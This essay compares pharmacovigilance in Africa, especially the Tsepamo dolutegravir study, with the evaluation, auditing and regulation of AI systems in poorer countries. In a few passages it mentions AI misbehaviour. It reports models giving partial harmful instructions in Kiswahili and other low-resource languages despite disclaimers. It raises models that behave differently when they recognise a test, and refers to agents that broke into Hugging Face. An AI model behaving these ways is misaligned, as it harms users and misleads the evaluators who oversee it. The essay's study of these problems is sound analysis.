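The most influential active monitoring in Africa, the Tsepamo Study, began as a check on a different medicine from the one it became known for. Researchers from Botswana and Harvard started it in August 2014 to find out whether the babies of women who took efavirenz, then a standard HIV treatment, were more likely to have neural tube defects. Efavirenz had caused malformations in monkeys, and doctors had reported a few affected babies. Neural tube defects occur when the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord fails to close in the first six weeks of pregnancy, often before the woman knows she is pregnant. They affect about one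 birth in 1,000 and are often fatal.

Zash, Holmes and colleagues (2019), in *Neural-Tube Defects and Antiretroviral Treatment Regimens in Botswana*, describe the method. Midwives at eight large government maternity wards, which handled about 45% of the country's births, examined every baby, including the stillborn. Research assistants copied details from the mother's records, including which HIV medicine she took and when she started it. If a midwife saw an abnormality, an assistant asked the mother for permission to photograph it. A geneticist in Boston classified the photographs without knowing what the mothers had taken. In 2018 the team added ten hospitals, which raised coverage to about 72% of births.

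In 2016 Botswana became the first African country to make dolutegravir its standard treatment for adults with HIV. Dolutegravir suppresses the virus better than efavirenz and has fewer side effects, but very few women anywhere had conceived while taking it. Midwives in Botswana were already examining every baby for an existing study, so the study could add the new medicine and use two years of earlier births for comparison.

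In May 2018, when a WHO group was about to recommend dolutegravir for most people with HIV, the Botswana team agreed to analyse its data more than a year early. *Optimizing responses to drug safety signals in pregnancy* (Mofenson, Pozniak and colleagues, 2019) reports that four of the 426 babies whose mothers were taking dolutegravir when they conceived had neural tube defects. That rate was 0.94%, compared with 0.12% for other HIV medicines.

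If the true rate were one in 1,000, a group of 426 would include four or more affected babies only about one time in 1,000, so the team had good reason to raise the alarm. But the figure depended on so few babies that the result would have been unremarkable if two of the four had been born at a hospital outside the study. Mofenson and colleagues calculate that it takes at least 2,000 pregnancies to rule out even a tripling of such a rare defect.

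Later births brought the estimate down.

| Results from | Defects among babies exposed to dolutegravir at conception | Rate (95% interval) | Rate for other HIV medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | 4 of 426 | 0.94% (0.37 to 2.4) | 0.12% |
| 2019 | 5 of 1,683 | 0.30% (0.13 to 0.69) | 0.10% |
| 2022 | 10 of 9,460 | 0.11% (0.06 to 0.19) | 0.11% |

The 2022 figures come from aidsmap's *Rate of neural tube defects is no higher on dolutegravir*. The 2020 estimate was 0.19%, and HIV i-Base's *Neural tube defects in two of 1000 conception exposures with dolutegravir* (2020) described the rate as apparently stabilising at about 0.2%, but it almost halved within two years.

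Zash, Diseko and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Tube Defects and Major External Structural Abnormalities by Antiretroviral Treatment Regimen*, found no detectable increase in neural tube defects among more than 11,000 pregnancies conceived on dolutegravir and recorded by August 2022. The rate was 0.53% for those conceived in 2017 and 0.09% in later years. The team's possible explanations for the higher 2017 rate are chance, an interaction between the medicine and something in the environment that year, such as low folate in the diet, or an unmeasured difference in the first women to receive it. Neural tube defects were also unusually common that year among all the births in the study.

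Hospitals in Eswatini, a lower-middle-income country, have since checked the finding independently. *Strengthening the evidence* reports that in 2020 and 2021 they found neural tube defects in 0.08% of births to 4,902 women who had been on dolutegravir before conception, the same rate as among women without HIV.

### What the early warning cost

No rich country could have supplied this evidence, which had to come from a place where large numbers of women took dolutegravir and somebody examined their babies. By early 2019 the international registry of HIV medicines in pregnancy had 247 pregnancies conceived on the drug, and eight other studies outside Botswana had 245 between them, together about a quarter of the 2,000 needed. Nearly three-quarters of the registry's reports came from the United States, although most women with HIV live in poorer countries.

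Botswana is an upper-middle-income country, though, and the study had funding from the US National Institutes of Health and expert help from Boston. Few poorer states could have set up such a study alone. By 2019 the American HIV programme PEPFAR was paying for similar monitoring of births in Uganda and Malawi.

The WHO still recommended dolutegravir in 2018 but advised caution for women who might become pregnant. Kenya and Zimbabwe went much further and withdrew it as an option for all women of childbearing age, even those using contraception, according to Be in the KNOW's *Dolutegravir, contraception and women's choice*. Many countries stopped introducing it until they had more data. PEPFAR had expected 80 to 90% of patients to be on dolutegravir by mid-2019, but countries fell far short, as aidsmap's *Dolutegravir recommended for all in new World Health Organization guidelines* (2019)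 reports.

By July 2019 the estimate had fallen to 0.30%, and WHO's *Update of recommendations on first- and second-line antiretroviral regimens* (2019) made dolutegravir the preferred treatment for everyone starting HIV treatment and advised telling women about the possible risk. Models suggested that the benefits, including fewer maternal deaths and fewer infections passed to babies and partners, probably outweighed a possible two extra defects per 1,000 pregnancies. While the signal remained, WHO weighed it against what women would lose without the medicine.

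Not all clinics caught up. *Persistent sex disparities in access to dolutegravir-based antiretroviral therapy in Latin America* (Fonseca, Ranadive and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of more than 20,000 patients in Brazil, Chile, Haiti and Honduras. Before and during the warning, women aged 16 to 49 who were new to treatment were 25% less likely than men of the same age to start on dolutegravir. After the WHO lifted the warning, that gap shrank to 3%, but women already on another treatment still switched to dolutegravir at a rate 21% lower than men's. Women over 50 were no less likely than men to get it, which suggests that worries about pregnancy explain much of the gap. Most of the patients were in Haiti, so the result may not hold for the whole region.

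Publishing the first estimate was still right, because a true rate near 1% would have meant hundreds of affected babies as millions of women changed treatment. The mistake was treating 0.94% as settled. An official who receives an early signal can publish the number of cases behind it, how many more people the study needs, and the date of the next count. Mofenson and colleagues also want the people who use a medicine to have a say before guidelines change. Women with HIV had asked to make their own informed choice, and a ban for all women of childbearing age took that choice away.

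### Following an AI tool

A ministry that introduces an AI dosing tool could monitor it in the same way. It could install the tool in 20 clinics and follow every child treated at five of them. A community health worker would visit or phone each family within ten days to ask how the child is. Staff at five similar clinics without the tool would do the same. All ten clinics would start some months before the tool arrives, so that the ministry knows how often wrong doses made children ill before then.

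This would in some ways be easier than monitoring a medicine, because the tool's log shows which children it was used for, whereas the Ivorian researchers could not watch patients take their tablets. But the supplier may replace the model during the study. If it does so after 1,000 children, the ministry has two groups of 1,000 instead of one of 2,000, and could miss a rare fault in both. The contract should therefore fix the version for the length of the study or at least require the supplier to record each change.

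Chatbots that people download themselves have no list of users to follow, so a sentinel hospital would suit them better. Staff could ask the parents of every baby with diarrhoea whether they had looked for advice on a phone, and compare the severely dehydrated babies with the milder cases. A comparison with healthy babies would be misleading, because parents of any sick baby may turn to a chatbot. The hospital could not calculate a rate per user without usage figures from the company.

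### Who designs the test and who runs it

Monitoring finds harm only after people have used a system. Testing can find some faults earlier, but it matters who designs the tests and who has the resources to run them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of control. Design authority means deciding what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing, data, funding and model access that the test needs.

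They applied this distinction to twelve African evaluation projects from late 2022 to 2025. Three researchers independently coded each project from public documents, then resolved their disagreements.

| Who held control | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders controlled the resources and all or most of the design | 4 | African hospitals supplied ultrasound scans for a study that a Barcelona team designed and analysed |
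| Africans designed the work, but outsiders controlled the resources or the project had none | 5 | AfroBench, a test of models in 64 African languages, ran on credits from Google and OpenAI |
| Africans designed the work and controlled all or some of the resources | 3 | Sunbird AI in Uganda tested speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu |

Only two of the twelve, Sunbird AI and SAfriSenti, reached a high level of independence. SAfriSenti is a South African project on how well models recognise the sentiment of posts in southern African languages. Neither was expensive to run. Sunbird used about 20 hours on high-end processors, which a foundation grant paid for, and SAfriSenti used university computers and some rented computing. The Barcelona team trained its model on a single ordinary graphics card, so a lack of hardware does not explain why the African hospitals had no part in the analysis.

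Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between resources and independence is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. They also code a foundation grant as under the evaluator's control but a company's free credits as only partly under it. The company can withdraw its credits, but a grant runs out too, and none of the twelve projects had secured the means to continue for long. The more useful finding is that projects with African designers and outside resources were never more than partly independent.

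### Kenya's part in the joint tests

Kenya has an AI safety institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, and is the only African member of the international network of such institutes. The network has published three joint exercises, in which members test the same models. Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the network's ten members did.

The report on the first joint exercise, a pilot in November 2024, does not describe Kenya's role. In the second exercise, in February 2025, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on its own platform and wrote the scoring guide, while Kenyan staff judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third, in July 2025, the institutes tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the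 tools the agents would use. It also translated the tests, judged answers and helped to analyse the cybersecurity results.

Kenya moved from judging answers to writing tasks, and its tasks extended the testing to risks that matter in the region. But Singapore ran the tasks and set the scoring, and there is no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise. Four institutes contributed substantially to the design of the third exercise without leading it, and Kenya was the only one of them that did not run models. The reports do not show whether Kenya could repeat its ten tasks when a new model comes out.

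Poverty is only part of the explanation, because there is no record of Canada running a model either. The documents do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles or had no alternative. The two models in the second exercise, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, are open-weight, so an institute with some rented computing could have downloaded them and repeated the tests without asking the developers. Adan and colleagues want each participant in future exercises to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part.

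### Failures in Kiswahili

The joint exercises also tested models in local languages. In the pilot, the institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge in 14 languages, and it did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The second exercise tested the safety of two models with more than 6,000 translated prompts, and their results in Swahili differed by up to 31 percentage points. Some answers opened with a disclaimer and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

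The gap between the models is the more useful result for a ministry. A buyer may assume that two chatbots with similar safety in English are equally safe in Kiswahili, and a gap that large shows why someone should check.

Automated scoring is less reliable in some of these languages. Evaluators often have one AI model judge another's answers, because people cannot read thousands of answers quickly. In the second exercise, the AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 15% in Telugu, which is spoken in India. In the third, disagreement ranged from 15 to 41%, depending on the judge, and was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili for most kinds of risk.

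Suppose a chatbot gives 300 answers in Kiswahili, of which 30 are dangerous, and the automated judge misclassifies 45 of the 300 (15%). The judge could then classify anywhere from 15 to 75 answers as dangerous. A tester could not tell from such a score whether an update had improved the chatbot. People who speak the language have to read the answers, or at least enough of them to measure the judge's errors.

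Adan and colleagues note that the institutes that built the scoring tools had the most control, and that the tools worked worst for languages whose speakers had the least control, though this does not prove that one caused the other. The tests included Telugu and Hindi, but the network had no Indian member, so no institute from the country where most speakers of these languages live was there to question the scores.

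### Auditing the systems already in use

Many of the AI systems that make decisions about people in poorer countries rank welfare applicants, flag patients or match job seekers to vacancies, and hardly anyone checks them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of such systems by outside evaluators over ten years in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia. By the strictest definition there were ten to fifteen, and none was a full published audit from sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia or the Caribbean. In Latin America alone, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms.

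Eticas, which published the paper, has an interest in the count because it carries out such audits on commission and did much of the work the paper describes. It would probably gain clients if funders followed the paper's advice and required audits. The paper also uses its categories loosely, describing the same Brazilian audit as second-party in one place and third-party in another. But even if the search missed half the audits, the total would be tiny compared with the number of systems.

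One of the Eticas audits examined a child-welfare system in a Latin American country that the paper does not name. The system scored 3.9 million children to help local offices decide whom to visit first. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, and the bodies that commissioned it never published it.

The system was supposed to find children whose rights were at risk, but it predicted which children would enter a programme that separates them from their families, because the developers found that easiest to predict. A child who suffered badly but never came to the agency's attention would not count as a case. Predicted risk rose as parents' education and local incomes fell, which fits Eticas's earlier worry that the system would mainly detect poverty. Indigenous children got higher scores although the developers had left indigenous status out of the model. The system also scored 16- and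 17-year-olds every month, whom the developers had excluded from its training and testing.

The system's advertised accuracy was also misleading. The developers reported 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but that number measures how well the model ranks all children, most of whom are plainly not at risk. About three children in 1,000 are separated from their families. The system flags the 5% of children with the highest scores, which catches 73% of those who will be separated. Among 100,000 children, it would flag 5,000, including 219 of the 300 who will be separated, and miss the other 81. A caseworker who read 0.94 as "94% accurate" might skip an unflagged child who needed a visit.

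The other audit examined Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospital staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits. Eticas examined 2,874 hospital records and published the full results. The system predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred, by design, so that it would miss few patients. But among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of its alarms for men were correct, compared with 39.3% of its alarms for women. It also missed a larger share of the women in danger than of the men in that age group. The exact gap is uncertain because the records came from one hospital and few patients under 40 die. Eticas advised the company to warn staff and recalibrate the system.

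Eticas examined the weights that the child-welfare model gave to its variables and found large ones on signals too rare to estimate reliably, such as a mother's drug use. The figures on Robot Laura's errors did not require looking inside the model. They came from a table of predictions and outcomes, with each patient's age and sex, which a hospital can produce for any system that makes predictions. Evaluators still need the operator's cooperation. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, could not get access, and published its method and its human rights findings instead.

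### Frontier models or local decisions

Galdon Clavell and Magaard use their count to criticise AI safety institutes. They argue that the institutes test the most advanced models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control, and that none is responsible for checking systems already in use. Rich countries have other forms of oversight besides the institutes, but most poorer countries do not. A team in Accra that copied the British institute would not check the software that ranks welfare applicants.

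The criticism goes a little too far, because the third joint exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which already harm people, and Kenya's tasks dealt with these harms. But the institutes tested models in a controlled setting, and none of the exercises followed real users.

The case for watching frontier models is that their worst risks cross borders and are hard to undo. Iluobe and Selvan call these structural risks, and they include both the concentration of power in a few companies and systems that pursue aims harmful to people. No national parliament can manage these risks alone, and countries that help make the rules early have more influence over them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could as easily have broken into a hospital network in a country that had never bought anything from OpenAI.

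A government might answer that it will deal with such risks once it has enough nurses. Iluobe and Selvan say this treats safety as a luxury good, and argue that disinformation, surveillance and job losses have already reached African countries. This is a reason to pay attention to AI risk in general, but a weak reason for a poor country to test frontier models, because these harms come from systems in use today. Iluobe and Selvan also suspect that governments neglect safety partly because large technology companies influence their priorities. If so, a small institute should not let companies or foreign partners choose its subjects.

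The two priorities compete for the same few engineers, but one test can sometimes serve both. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that models produce more harmful content in languages with little online text. Someone might therefore get dangerous help from a frontier model by asking in one of these languages, which would endanger people everywhere. Speakers of Hausa or Telugu can check for this better than the British institute can.

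A country with five evaluators should have them work mostly on local systems and local languages. Other institutes already test models for hacking and biological risks, but nobody else will check the country's welfare software. One evaluator should still read the foreign evaluations and attend the network's meetings, so that the country doesn't first learn of frontier risks from the news.

### What a small team can test

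Experts disagree about how much outside testers can learn about a model. Adan and colleagues cite research that finds ordinary access, which shows testers only a model's inputs and outputs, insufficient for a rigorous audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard reply that evaluators mostly need to study outcomes, and that the black box is largely a myth. Both views can be right because they address different questions.

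| Question | What a team needs | Possible with ordinary access? |
|---|---|---|
| Does a chatbot give worse advice in Hausa than in English? | An account, a set of questions and bilingual clinicians | Yes |
| Do its safeguards fail in a local language? | The same, with people who can recognise harmful answers | Yes |
| Does a scoring system make more mistakes about women or poor districts? | The operator's records of predictions and outcomes | Yes, without any access to the model |
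| Does a model behave differently when it recognises a test? | Often the model's internal workings or the developer's help | Only in part |
| Was a company's closed model safe before release? | Early access from the developer | No |

To answer the first question, a team could ask nurses to write down 300 questions that mothers ask about sick babies, put each to the chatbot in Hausa and English, and have two bilingual clinicians mark the answers independently. At two minutes an answer, each clinician would need about 20 hours to mark all 600.

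Suppose 26 Hausa answers and eight English answers are dangerous. Four questions got dangerous answers in both languages, so 22 failed only in Hausa and four only in English. If language made no difference, the questions that failed in only one language should split roughly evenly. A split as uneven as 22 to four would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tries, so the team could confidently report that the chatbot is less safe in Hausa. If none of 300 answers were dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers would probably be under 1%, though only for questions like these.

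The test questions are the team's main asset. The team should keep some of them private so that developers can't train a model to pass the test. It should ask each new version of a model the same questions, so a second round takes only the clinicians' time. The team should also pay for its own accounts where it can, because free credits expire and the company providing them can refuse to renew them after an unwelcome result.

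## Legal power, money and staff

If a ministry's test shows that a chatbot gives more dangerous answers in Hausa than in English, the ministry can publish the result, write to the company and wait for a response. A medicines regulator with a similar finding has more options, because no company may legally sell a medicine in the country without the regulator's licence.

### What a licence allows

If the regulator suspects that a malaria medicine caused a girl's jaw to lock, it can demand the company's safety data from every country, including cases that never reached VigiBase, and then order a new warning on the label. If a batch contains the wrong ingredient, the regulator can order a recall, and if the company refuses, it can suspend the licence. A national centre without these powers can only give advice.

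Many African centres have little legal backing. Of the 18 leaders whom Ampadu and colleagues interviewed, three said they had a law or legal framework that specifically mentioned pharmacovigilance. One country began work on such a law in 2003 and was still working on it in 2015. Some centres relied on a general product safety clause in the law that set up the regulator.

An office may perform well overall despite a weak legal basis. *Pharmacovigilance systems in resource-limited settings* gave Sierra Leone's regulator 79% overall, with full marks for generating and managing signals but two points out of six for policy, law and regulation.

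Eswatini launched a national policy on drug safety monitoring in December 2021, while taking part in PAVIA, a European-funded project that worked on such monitoring in Eswatini, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Tanzania from 2018 to 2023. The country's medicines act does not cover drug safety monitoring, and the regulations that would give the policy force were still waiting for approval when the project ended. A member of the country's medicines unit said, "you cannot hold anyone accountable to a policy".

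### What drug companies must do

Ghana's law requires every licensed company to appoint a qualified person for drug safety, so that the regulator has someone to contact. Other common duties are to pass on case reports by a deadline and to submit periodic safety reports, which summarise everything the company has learned about a medicine over a set period.

Nwokike, Ludeman and Thumm (2013), in *Comparative Analysis of Pharmacovigilance Systems in Five Asian Countries*, found that companies had to report adverse drug reactions in Cambodia, the Philippines and Thailand, but not in Bangladesh or Nepal.

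| Duty in 2013 | Philippines | Thailand |
|---|---|---|
| Report a serious reaction | Within 7 days | Within 24 hours to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Report other reactions | Every quarter | Within 60 days |
| Send periodic safety reports | Every six months | For selected products |
| Monitor a new medicine closely | For three years | For two years |

Since 1991, Thailand has approved new medicines conditionally for two years. During that time the pack carries a blue triangle, only hospitals and other health facilities may supply the medicine, and doctors must supervise its use closely. The company must report reactions and submit a summary at the end of the two years. It then gets a full licence if there were no serious problems or if the benefits outweigh them.

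Companies often fell short of these duties. Of the 38 drug companies in the assessment, 16 collected case reports, kept them in a database and passed them to the local regulator. Fifteen had no reporting form available, although every country had a national one. Only 19 of 37 had set money aside for drug safety in 2011.

Far more companies, 25 of 35, had an internal rule that required staff to report reactions. Nwokike and colleagues think this is because regulators in rich countries make multinationals report reactions from everywhere they sell a product. Some companies were therefore probably sending reports to Europe or the United States but not to the local regulator. Nwokike later wrote that the industry did only the minimum that local law required. The figures rely heavily on interviews, and company staff had reason to give a favourable account, so actual compliance may have been worse.

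Foreign AI law will not give lower-income states the same side benefit as foreign drug law. European drug rules require companies to collect reports of serious reactions from patients anywhere in the world, whereas under the AI Act, reports go to the EU country where the incident happened. A state that wants reports about its own people will have to ask for them.

### Three successes and three failures

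Ampadu and colleagues asked each of the 18 leaders to describe three activities that had gone well and three that had gone badly, and to explain why. They then matched each of the 108 stories with the resource that had mattered most.

| Resource | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and infrastructure | 16 | 13 |
| Law and political backing | 13 | 12 |
| Staff and expertise | 9 | 13 |
| Money | 8 | 15 |
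| Working relationships | 8 | 1 |

Successes often involved a new tool, such as online reporting, or political support, such as permission to place safety officers in the regions. Lack of money was the most common reason for failure. Fourteen of the 18 leaders said they had no dedicated budget. One leader could propose activities, but the director of the regulator decided which to fund.

The totals are equal because every leader had to name three of each, so they do not show how often centres fail. The interviews lasted only 15 to 25 minutes, and a leader may find it easier to blame the ministry's budget than their own decisions. But leaders in Namibia and Nigeria, which had the most developed systems in the study, also complained of too few staff, so the shortage is not limited to new centres.

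Staff who do get training often leave. One leader said only two of every ten people trained were still there a year or two later, because the others had moved to better employers. Some of those employers are the development organisations that support the centres. Another leader admitted that companies sometimes know more about drug safety than the regulator does, and some centres had to ask a company what to do with the documents it had sent them.

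An AI office would probably have even more trouble keeping staff than a drug safety office, since an engineer who can read a chatbot's logs can also work for a bank or a foreign company. Without such staff, the legal power to demand a developer's incident records would provide little check on the developer, because officials would have to ask the developer what the records mean.

### What donor money bought

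Donors to HIV, malaria and tuberculosis programmes paid for much of what African drug safety centres have. Donor projects paid half of one centre's staff, and in Ethiopia an American non-profit, Management Sciences for Health, placed a full-time employee in the centre. The leader of Sierra Leone's centre counted a change in malaria treatment among its successes and credited it to close work with the malaria programme.

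Donors chose what to pay for. Some disease programmes supplied reporting systems that worked only for vaccines, so a centre could end up with several systems that did not connect. Leaders described fitting their work plans to the donor's agenda even when their own needs were different. Ampadu and colleagues write that safety monitoring sometimes almost stopped when donors changed priorities.

Donors also tended to pay for collecting reports but not for using them. During the GSK and PATH training project, Malawi's expert committee could not meet to assess the new reports. The WHO had trained the committee, but it had no money for meetings and nobody to organise them. Côte d'Ivoire's committee did not meet during the project's 18 months, for the same reasons. Malawi did not hire anyone to manage the data until 20 months after the work began.

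Reporting continued after the project ended and the mentors left. By the time Stegmann and colleagues published their account in 2022, Malawi's total had passed 1,000 reports, up from 511 at the end of the project. Côte d'Ivoire had sent more than 3,000 reports to VigiBase since February 2020. But by then both countries were vaccinating against COVID-19 and other donors had started their own projects, so these figures do not show that the training had a lasting effect.

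### The centre at the University of Kinshasa

The Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of the world's poorest countries, reduced its dependence on donors by building on institutions that already had funding. *Development of a pharmacovigilance system in a resource-limited country* (Nzolo, Kuemmerle et al., 2019) describes how the health and education ministries agreed to place the national centre at the University of Kinshasa in 2009. The centre belongs to a unit of 21 doctors and nine pharmacists. The university pays them a basic salary for teaching and research, so they keep their jobs when a grant ends.

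The centre also relies on disease programmes for part of its network. The programmes against river blindness and sleeping sickness collect reports and bring them to the centre, which enters and analyses them. The malaria programme leaves the collecting to the centre. Funders working in the provinces have given the centre's local contacts internet access or carried sealed envelopes of reports to the capital.

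By 2019 the centre had sent more than 15,000 reports to VigiBase, making the country one of the most active reporters in sub-Saharan Africa. With roughly 80 million people, the country averaged about 20 reports per million people a year over ten years, a tenth of the usual benchmark.

The university paid salaries but not travel. The centre was active in only 115 of the country's 518 health zones, and its visits to clinics usually stopped when a grant ran out. Clinic staff still noticed reactions after that but had no way to send in the forms. A system for reporting by text message covered 50 health zones and ended when its funding did. Nobody paid for signal detection, so the centre's staff often set it aside for work that had a grant.

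The university setting also had disadvantages. For several years the centre's staff were more interested in publishing papers than in answering the ministry's questions. They also dealt directly with clinics and did little to involve provincial health authorities. As a result, the provincial centres they later set up struggled. Companies still reported poorly because the rules governing them were weak.

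Nzolo and colleagues, most of whom work at the centre, claim that a country can build such a system without guaranteed funding. That claim needs a qualification. The centre had money from the WHO, the Global Fund and others but could not count on it, and it survived because its core staff did not depend on this donor money.

A university could host an AI incident office in the same way, and its computer science department might attract engineers a ministry could not afford. The agreement between the government and the university should state which questions the government wants answered and how soon, or the staff may study whatever is easiest to publish.

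### PAVIA's workarounds

When PAVIA ended, none of its four countries had enough money for the core tasks of drug safety monitoring, and how they funded them had hardly changed. The project's final report, a blueprint for other countries, is most useful for its account of how officials coped with the shortage.

- Nigeria's regulator used pharmacy interns, whom it paid from its general budget, to clear a backlog of reports waiting for data entry.
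- Nigeria's policy of 2020 turned hospital safety committees into units, because a unit can have its own line in a hospital's budget and a committee cannot.
- Ethiopia's regulator won three years of money from a finance ministry fund that combines government and donor contributions. The government supplied 20%.
- Eswatini wanted to charge importers and pharmacies fees, but it has no medicines regulator with the legal authority to collect them.

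One person can make a large difference in such small systems. When the officer responsible for drug safety in Eswatini's tuberculosis programme left, colleagues who already had too much to do took over the task, and the number of reports dropped sharply.

Nigeria's rules put safety duties on the company that holds a medicine's licence, but health programmes were using new tuberculosis medicines that nobody had registered in the country, so no company was responsible for them. The 2020 policy made the programmes report reactions themselves and appoint a qualified person for safety, and the health ministry has since placed one in the tuberculosis programme. A ministry that installs a freely downloadable AI model on clinic tablets may likewise have no supplier to hold responsible, and would then have to name someone itself.

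The project's partners wrote the blueprint, chose the examples and decided not to require proof of effectiveness, which they considered difficult to obtain. The workarounds are therefore plausible ideas with little evidence behind them, though most would cost almost nothing to try.

### AI laws outside the rich countries

Most AI products need no licence, so most governments have none to suspend. Vietnam has gone furthest towards changing that. It was a lower-middle-income country when it passed its Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, which took effect on 1 March 2026. Providers must classify their systems by risk and notify the science ministry before medium- or high-risk ones go into use. A foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a contact point in Vietnam, and for some systems a commercial presence or an authorised representative.

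Vietnam's law also requires the developer or provider to fix, suspend or withdraw a system after a serious incident and tell the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident too. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* found no such duty outside the EU, California and New York, so it seems to have missed Vietnam's. There is little evidence yet on whether companies obey. Systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health, education and finance.

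India had no general AI law as of September 2025. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, examined its telecommunications act, cybersecurity rules and data protection act. All three deal with attacks and data breaches, but none requires a report when an AI system works badly for other reasons. A phone operator would not have to report network management software that slowly begins to give one district worse service, or a spam filter that blocks genuine messages.

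Agarwal and Nene propose adding high-risk AI failures to the telecoms rules and having an existing government body collect the reports. They warn against copying the EU's threshold for infrastructure, a "serious and irreversible disruption", because it would exclude most of these failures. A practical advantage of their proposal for poor states is that the licence already exists. A telecoms operator, a bank or a private hospital needs the government's permission to operate, so a regulator can demand incident reports from it even if the AI developer is abroad and refuses to answer.

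Kazakhstan, an upper-middle-income country, has had a law since January 2026 that bans certain uses of AI and requires labels on AI-generated content. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that included duties to report serious incidents, but the lower house had not voted on it by the end of 2025. Nigeria's parliament was considering rules for high-risk AI in early 2026. Kenya published a national AI strategy in March 2025, but, like Eswatini's policy, it does not bind companies.

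In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court suspended the social network X, which had closed its Brazilian office and had no legal representative in the country. The court let X return in October, after it had named a representative, paid its fines and complied with orders to block accounts. The duty to have a local representative worked because the court was willing to shut out a service with millions of Brazilian users.

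### The blocks on Grok

In January 2026 three South-East Asian governments blocked the AI chatbot Grok after users of X asked it to turn photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines within a week. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent the company two notices, and objected that the replies it received relied mainly on users reporting the images.

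On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The Philippines and Malaysia restored access later that month. Indonesia restored it on 1 February, on condition that X kept its written promises.

It is hard to tell how much the blocks contributed, because authorities that could threaten far more of the company's income were also acting. Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on the day X changed its policy. India got a response without a block. On 2 January it gave X 72 hours to act or risk losing its legal protection from liability for users' posts, and X removed about 3,500 items and more than 600 accounts.

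The blocks showed that a government can act within days, before it has an AI law, and that the company will then negotiate. But the three countries have well over 400 million people, and the harm was publicly visible on X. A ministry that suspects a chatbot of giving bad advice in Hausa would have a weaker case and, in most countries, a much smaller market.

### What might go wrong

A company may decide that a small country's market does not justify the work of complying with its rules. Drug companies already leave some medicines unregistered where sales would not cover the cost of registration. Companies have also withdrawn services, or threatened to, in large markets. When Brazil's data protection authority stopped Meta from training AI on Brazilians' posts in July 2024, the company temporarily switched off its generative AI features there. In 2025 Meta told a Nigerian court that fines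 of about $290 million might force it to close Facebook and Instagram in the country, though it stayed. Both countries have more than 200 million people. Malawi has about a tenth as many, so companies are likely to withdraw more readily there.

The risk that a company will leave the market depends largely on what compliance costs. A named contact who must answer within a few days costs little compared with a staffed local office. To keep costs down, a small state could accept the incident form that a company already uses for the EU, and neighbouring states could agree to recognise the same representative.

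Rules may also have no effect because nobody enforces them. New York City requires employers that use hiring algorithms to have them audited for bias and to publish the results. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, fewer than 5% of the employers covered did so. If a rich city can't get most companies to publish an audit, a ministry with two officials will not get much from a broad AI act. It would do better with a few duties that it can check, such as requiring each supplier to public hospitals to name a contact, and it could publish the names of suppliers that have not done so.

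I think the third objection, that blocking a service harms the people who use it, is the strongest. Indonesia's block took away every use of Grok to stop one, and people who knew how to use a virtual private network could get round it. The loss was probably small because other chatbots were available. It would be larger for nurses who depended on a single tool in their own language, and patients might suffer if the tool gave good advice most of the time. Medicines regulators face the same problem when they withdraw a drug, but they can restrict it instead, as the United States did with rosiglitazone. For AI, a government can ask the developer to switch off one feature, or tell public clinics to stop using the tool for children's doses but keep using it for adults'. It can do neither unless it can reach somebody at the company.

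### Conditions attached to grants

Galdon Clavell and Magaard propose a source of pressure that needs no new law. Development banks, aid agencies and foundations pay for many of the AI systems that governments in poorer countries use. The two estimate dedicated funding for AI in development at $350 million to $600 million a year, mostly from about a dozen institutions, and know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. They want funders to adopt five conditions:

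1. An independent evaluation, in proportion to the system's power over people, which the project's own budget pays for.
2. A focus on what happens to people, with communities and local experts involved, and not only on the model.
3. Checks on AI risk within the vetting and impact evaluation that funders already do.
4. A contract that secures publication before anyone knows the results.
5. Spending on open tests that work with any company's model.

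They add that evaluators should be based in the regions where the systems operate. The fourth condition responds to their experience with two reports that remained unreleased, the child-welfare audit and a report on how a national employment service matched more than 25,000 registered job seekers with vacancies.

They also point to a precedent in medicine. In 2005 medical journal editors began to require researchers to register a trial in advance if they wanted to publish it, and registrations on the main American register tripled within two years. But the editors could keep rejecting researchers who failed to comply, whereas a funder loses most of its influence over a project once it has made the last payment.

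Countries had to send 20 case reports to join the WHO's drug monitoring programme. Ampadu and colleagues observed that most African centres seemed to do the bare minimum to join, and that activity then slowed dramatically, with few exceptions. If a funder requires only a single evaluation before launch, evaluation could easily lapse in the same way. The funder could instead ask for one every year and hold back part of the money until the latest report is public.

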